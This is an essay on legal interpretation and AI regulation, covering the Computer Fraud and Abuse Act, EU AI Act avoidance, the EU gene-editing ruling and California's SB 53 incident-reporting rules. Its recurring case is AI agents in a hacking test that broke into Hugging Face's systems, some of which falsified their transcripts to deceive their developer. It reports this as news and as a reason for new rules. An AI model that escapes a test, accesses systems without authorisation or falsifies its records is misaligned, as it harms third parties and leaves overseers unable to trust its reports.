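AI agents that break into computers raise this problem again. LawAI, an institute that researches law and AI, thinks there is a "colorable argument" that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers the recent incidents, although courts would first have to resolve hard questions about intent and corporate responsibility. It wants prosecutors to test the argument, and Congress to amend the Act so that it explicitly covers developers and deployers whose agents recklessly cause unauthorised access. Amending the Act is fairer. A test prosecution would also clarify the law, but the first defendant would be prosecuted before it was clear whether the Act applied.

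### Why a duty to report can be read more broadly

A duty to report an incident or test a product is usually less of a burden than a criminal conviction, and wrongly imposing one is easier to undo. A developer who reports an incident unnecessarily loses a few days of staff time. Regulated companies have lawyers and can ask the regulator in advance what a duty covers, whereas a car thief can't realistically ask whether a criminal law applies. A report also gives officials the information they need to judge whether they should have required it.

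Regulators can also adopt a new reading of a rule without punishing people who broke it before the reading was announced. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the company had distilled solvent contaminated with toxic chemicals to reuse part of it. The US Environmental Protection Agency said its disposal rules forbade this and fined the company $25,000. The appeals court accepted the agency's reading as permissible but threw out the fine, because the rules had not given fair warning of that reading. A regulator enforcing the rule about testing chatbots could similarly announce that "chatbot" will include agents without a chat window from the next quarter, and not fine anyone who released an untested agent before then.

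This argument is weaker for more burdensome duties. Testing a powerful model may take weeks and delay a release, and a requirement to get approval first can keep a product off the market. Large fines also make a reporting duty look more like a criminal law. The European Court of Human Rights treats some heavy administrative fines as criminal penalties, even if the statute doesn't call them criminal.

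### Designing around the rule

Reading a rule narrowly can also cause problems, because companies can design products to fall outside it. If a rule covers only chatbots that have a chat window, a developer can avoid it by removing the window.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines how companies might practice "avoision" under the EU's AI Act, meaning conduct that complies with the letter of a law, defeats its intent and saves the company money. Companies have good reason to obey the letter of the Act because its fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue. They also have a financial reason to do no more, since estimates cited in the paper put the cost of bringing some systems into compliance at up to €400,000.

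Yew and colleagues sort these strategies into three tiers, according to which part of the law the company avoids.

| What the company avoids | Historical example | Possible version under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The law's scope | Seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops that the EU's rules on genetically modified organisms did not regulate | Put a human reviewer on top of a system and argue that it no longer runs autonomously on a machine |
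| Its duties, through an exemption | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research | Use the open-source or research exemption while keeping key details private |
| A heavily regulated category | Chrysler designed a small 2001 model to count as a light truck, which faced easier environmental rules than a passenger car | Arrange products and contracts so that a system is not high-risk or another company is its provider |

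The AI strategies are mostly predictions. Yew and colleagues acknowledge little documented avoidance of the Act so far, so they rely on historical evidence, which is mixed. The seed example is the least convincing, because breeders were using radiation and chemicals decades before the EU regulated genetic modification, and legislators deliberately exempted those methods.

In other cases, courts rejected the manoeuvre. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic whaling permits were not "for purposes of scientific research". Ford imported vans with rear seats to pay the low American tariff on passenger vehicles, then removed the seats and sold the vans for carrying cargo. An appeals court ruled in 2019 that they were already cargo vans when imported, and Ford later agreed to pay $365 million. Judges could reach these results because deciding what counts as "scientific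 research", or what a vehicle is intended for, requires judgement. They would have much less discretion with a numerical threshold.

Adding a human reviewer also seems a fairly weak way to avoid the AI Act. Yew and colleagues argue that a system giving advice a person can ignore may have no real autonomy. But the Act's definition of an AI system requires only some degree of autonomy and lists "recommendations" among the outputs, so a program that works out a recommendation by itself probably qualifies. Their concern about how human review works in practice is sounder, since a reviewer may approve almost everything.

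A redesign is a problem when it removes the feature named in the rule and leaves the danger in place. But if a company adds a reviewer to avoid the Act and the reviewer carefully checks each decision, people may be about as safe as they would have been under the Act.

### A simple cost comparison

A rough calculation can help someone weigh these risks. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let p be the chance that the new system engages the rule's purpose, L the loss from wrongly leaving the system out, and C the cost of wrongly including it. On this approach, the decision-maker extends the rule when

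p × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose L is 100 and C is 5, in any unit of money.

| Chance that the purpose is engaged | Expected loss from leaving the system out | Expected cost of including it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 | Extend |
| 0.02 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 0.98 × 5 = 4.9 | Do not extend |

The two sides are equal when p = C / (L + C), here 5 / 105, or about 0.048. A regulator could therefore reasonably extend a light reporting duty to a system that probably isn't dangerous. If the rule instead creates a criminal offence, and the harm of wrongly including someone (C) is 1,000 because that person goes to prison, the break-even point rises to 1,000 / 1,100, or about 0.91.

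The comparison assumes that including the system prevents the whole loss. If a required test would catch only half the dangers, the benefit at p = 0.10 falls from 10 to 5, barely above the cost of 4.5. The comparison also leaves out what the company spends on compliance when the purpose does apply, how other companies will redesign their products in response, and whether the next regulator will treat the extension as a precedent.

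The estimate of L can also determine the result on its own. If someone claims that the loss would be 10,000 instead of 100, the break-even point drops to about 0.0005, and the formula would justify extending the rule to almost anything. Estimates of rare disasters are often little better than guesses, so a regulator should probably cap L at the highest value the evidence supports, or at least publish its figure so that others can challenge it.

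The formula also omits authority and fair warning. Holmes freed McBoyle on those grounds, not by weighing expected harms. Even if p were 0.99, a court would have no power to create a crime, and a defendant could legitimately complain if it did.

### Gene editing and the safety record

The EU's Court of Justice has faced a similar decision outside AI, and its ruling shows how long a cautious default can last. A 2001 directive requires developers of genetically modified organisms to assess the risks and get authorisation before releasing them. It exempts organisms produced by mutagenesis, which changes an organism's own genes without inserting foreign DNA. In 2001, breeders did this mainly by exposing seeds or cells to radiation or chemicals and selecting useful mutants. Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR, which can change a chosen spot in the genome, came later.

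A French farmers' union and other groups argued that the exemption should not cover the new techniques, and a French court referred the question to the Court of Justice. The directive's annex simply lists "mutagenesis". Advocate General Michal Bobek, who advised the Court, thought the exemption could include new forms of it.

The Court disagreed in *Confédération paysanne* (C-528/16), decided in July 2018. It held that the exemption covers only techniques that are conventionally used in a number of applications and have a "long safety record", a phrase from one of the directive's recitals. The Court thought the new techniques might pose risks similar to those of inserting foreign genes. Exempting them, it reasoned, would undermine the directive's aim of protecting health and the environment and conflict with the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act before the science is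 certain.

The Court's reading is defensible as interpretation. Gene-edited plants fitted the directive's general definition of a genetically modified organism, so the Court did not have to stretch it. The Court narrowed an exception, which seems less troubling than creating a new duty, although it relied heavily on a recital to do so. Nobody faced prison, and a seed company that was unsure of the law could ask before planting.

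The result was harder to defend on scientific grounds. Radiation causes many random mutations and gene editing usually causes fewer and more predictable ones, yet the directive regulated gene editing more strictly. Gene editing can also produce a plant that nobody can distinguish from a natural mutant, which makes the duty hard to enforce. Authorisation is also slow and expensive, so few companies had much reason to grow edited crops in Europe and build up the record that might have earned an exemption.

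Changing the result required legislation. The European Commission proposed a regulation in July 2023, and negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in December 2025, more than seven years after the ruling. The deal still needed formal approval from both institutions. Under it, authorities would treat an edited plant much like a conventional one if its changes could also have arisen in nature or through ordinary breeding. Other edited plants, and any edited to tolerate herbicides, would stay under the rules for genetically modified organisms.

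A similar default could make sense for an AI architecture whose reasoning nobody can read, since developers understand its failures less well than those of ordinary chatbots. But whoever adopts the default should specify what evidence would end it and who will examine that evidence. Europe's default for gene-edited crops had no such process, so only new legislation could end it.

### Where interpretation runs out in California

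The Court could include edited plants because the directive's wording allowed it, but the wording of California's SB 53 leaves little room for extension. The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, lists four kinds of incident. The table applies them to the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

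| Kind of incident | What else the definition requires | Does it cover the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's parameters without authorisation | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | No |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No |
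| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the deception | Arguable |

Only the last row leaves room for interpretation. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts, which looks like deceiving the developer. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception probably doesn't apply, because this was a test of hacking ability. But OpenAI would also have to decide whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", a judgement that LawAI says developers can't make with confidence. If the agents had escaped and attacked Hugging Face without deceiving anyone, this argument would fail too.

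SB 53's purpose strongly favours reporting. In the statute's findings, the legislature mentions AI-enabled hacking and loss of control, and says that timely reports let the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. But no ordinary meaning of "causing death or bodily injury" covers a stolen password. The statute avoids one problem with the EU's reporting rule by defining property as "tangible or intangible", but that makes little difference while the damage has to exceed $1 billion.

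The law's other scope term, "frontier model", is just as rigid, because the reporting duty covers only models above the threshold of 10^26 operations. LawAI notes that public information doesn't confirm whether the internal OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was above that threshold. For models below the threshold, AGORA's text encourages developers to report incidents but doesn't require it.

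SB 53 has a procedure for keeping some of its definitions current. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, this guidance should keep the law responsive to technological change. The procedure could fix an outdated compute threshold, but the department can only advise the legislature. The procedure also doesn't cover "critical safety incident", the definition that failed first.

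### The proposed repairs

Governor Newsom tried to get that definition changed. He signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September, directing the Government Operations Agency to recommend amendments to the state's AI safety laws by 16 November. The amendments were to address an updated incident definition that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and cover recently reported ones. The agency also had to consider placing independent evaluators inside AI laboratories, verifying companies' safety reports, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), some of these measures were in the bill he vetoed in 2024. An executive order can't amend a statute, so the reporting duty stayed the same.

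LawAI published a set of amendments in response. Its first priority is to make certain events reportable when they happen, whether or not anyone gets hurt:

- someone accesses, alters or copies the parameters of an unreleased model without authorisation;
- a model circumvents its developer's controls;
- a model carries out a cyberattack autonomously;
- critical infrastructure suffers damage or disruption.

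These are observable events, so a developer would not have to estimate catastrophic risk to decide whether to report them. LawAI would add a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, since otherwise a company could avoid reporting them by not looking for them.

It would also attach the duty to the developer instead of the model. A company that has trained a frontier model would have to report incidents involving any of its foundation models, including unreleased ones and ones still in training. LawAI expects smaller training runs to produce models more capable than today's best, and this change would keep those models covered if a frontier developer trained them. It would not cover a dangerous model from a start-up that has never trained one above the threshold.

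LawAI also wants developers to report near misses and anything else they believe bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. This is in some tension with its criticism of SB 53's subjective standard. LawAI replies that a duty based on what the developer actually believes creates no legal uncertainty. That is probably true, but under such a duty a company that takes its own incidents less seriously would have less to report.

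Two other proposals would let the Office of Emergency Services add new kinds of reportable incident by regulation, without waiting for the legislature, and investigate incidents by compelling records and testimony and examining the systems involved. At present, the law requires a developer to supply only a "short and plain statement" of what happened and leaves any follow-up report up to the developer.

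California published its own recommendations on 18 November. The governor's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists wider incident reporting, independent testing during training and deployment, and power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It also proposes baseline standards for all AI companies, which would apply to many companies that the compute threshold doesn't cover and could burden the small firms that SB 53 was written to spare. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the deadline for reporting a critical incident would shrink from 15 days to 48 hours. The shorter deadline would be useful only if the definition of a critical incident also changes, because incidents outside that definition have no reporting deadline.

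None of this is law yet. Legislators could not propose bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly once he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it had knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He relies on public nuisance and on a ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices, older laws that weren't written for AI and don't depend on a compute threshold or on anyone's injury. Such broad laws rarely go out of date, but a developer can't learn from them how to run a test safely. It may find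 out what counted as "unfair" only when a court rules on something it has already done.

### Who should decide

The California case has involved nearly everyone who might adapt a rule. The table compares the main candidates.

| Decider | Speed | What it can change | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Days or weeks | Its own policies | Mainly the company itself |
| A regulator | Weeks or months for guidance, often years for a new regulation | How it enforces the law, and regulations that the statute allows | Courts and the legislature |
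| A court | Months or years, and only after someone sues | The accepted meaning of existing words | Higher courts and the legislature |
| A legislature | Usually years, occasionally weeks | The rule itself, including crimes and penalties | Voters, and courts where a constitution applies |

Companies should act first because they know about a new tool or architecture before anyone else does, and they don't need permission to test more than the law requires. But they shouldn't make the final decision on whether a safeguard has become unnecessary, because they gain from a faster release and outsiders bear much of the risk.

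Regulators are usually best placed to extend reporting and testing duties. They see incidents from several companies, employ technical staff, and can publish their interpretation of a rule before enforcing it. But their authority varies between countries. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes, so an American agency that interprets its powers broadly is now more likely to lose in court.

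Some of the work may pass to private auditors. California has approved a system of independent organisations that assess AI models. These organisations add expertise, but they also have their own interests. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reports. The governor's experts suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them.

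Courts are good at settling what the words of an existing rule mean, because both sides get a hearing and judges have to give reasons. They are poorly suited to designing a new safety regime. A judge can decide whether Perplexity entered Amazon's computers but can't set up an incident-reporting office or order a study of near misses. Courts also take disputes as people bring them, so a question that matters to everyone may wait years for a suitable case.

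New crimes, and duties heavy enough to keep a product off the market, should come from a legislature. Legislatures can be slow, as the fourteen years after *McBoyle* suggest, but within weeks of the High Court's ruling, the British Parliament banned placing cloned embryos in women. Legislatures seem to act fastest when a court has just exposed a gap that alarms the public. This is one reason for judges to say plainly that a law has a gap instead of stretching the law's wording to cover it.

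Legislators can also decide in advance who will update a rule. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act, and either Parliament or the member states can block the change. LawAI has proposed that California's emergency office add new incident types by regulation, which would also let officials respond within months. The danger is that officials gradually extend a narrow law to companies that legislators chose to leave alone.

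An expiry date would limit that danger. The legislature could let the emergency office add a type of incident at once, for reporting only, and have the addition lapse after 18 months unless legislators voted to keep it. Companies would start reporting sandbox escapes almost immediately, and legislators would have those reports as evidence when they voted. If the reports proved useless, the duty could lapse without a repeal.
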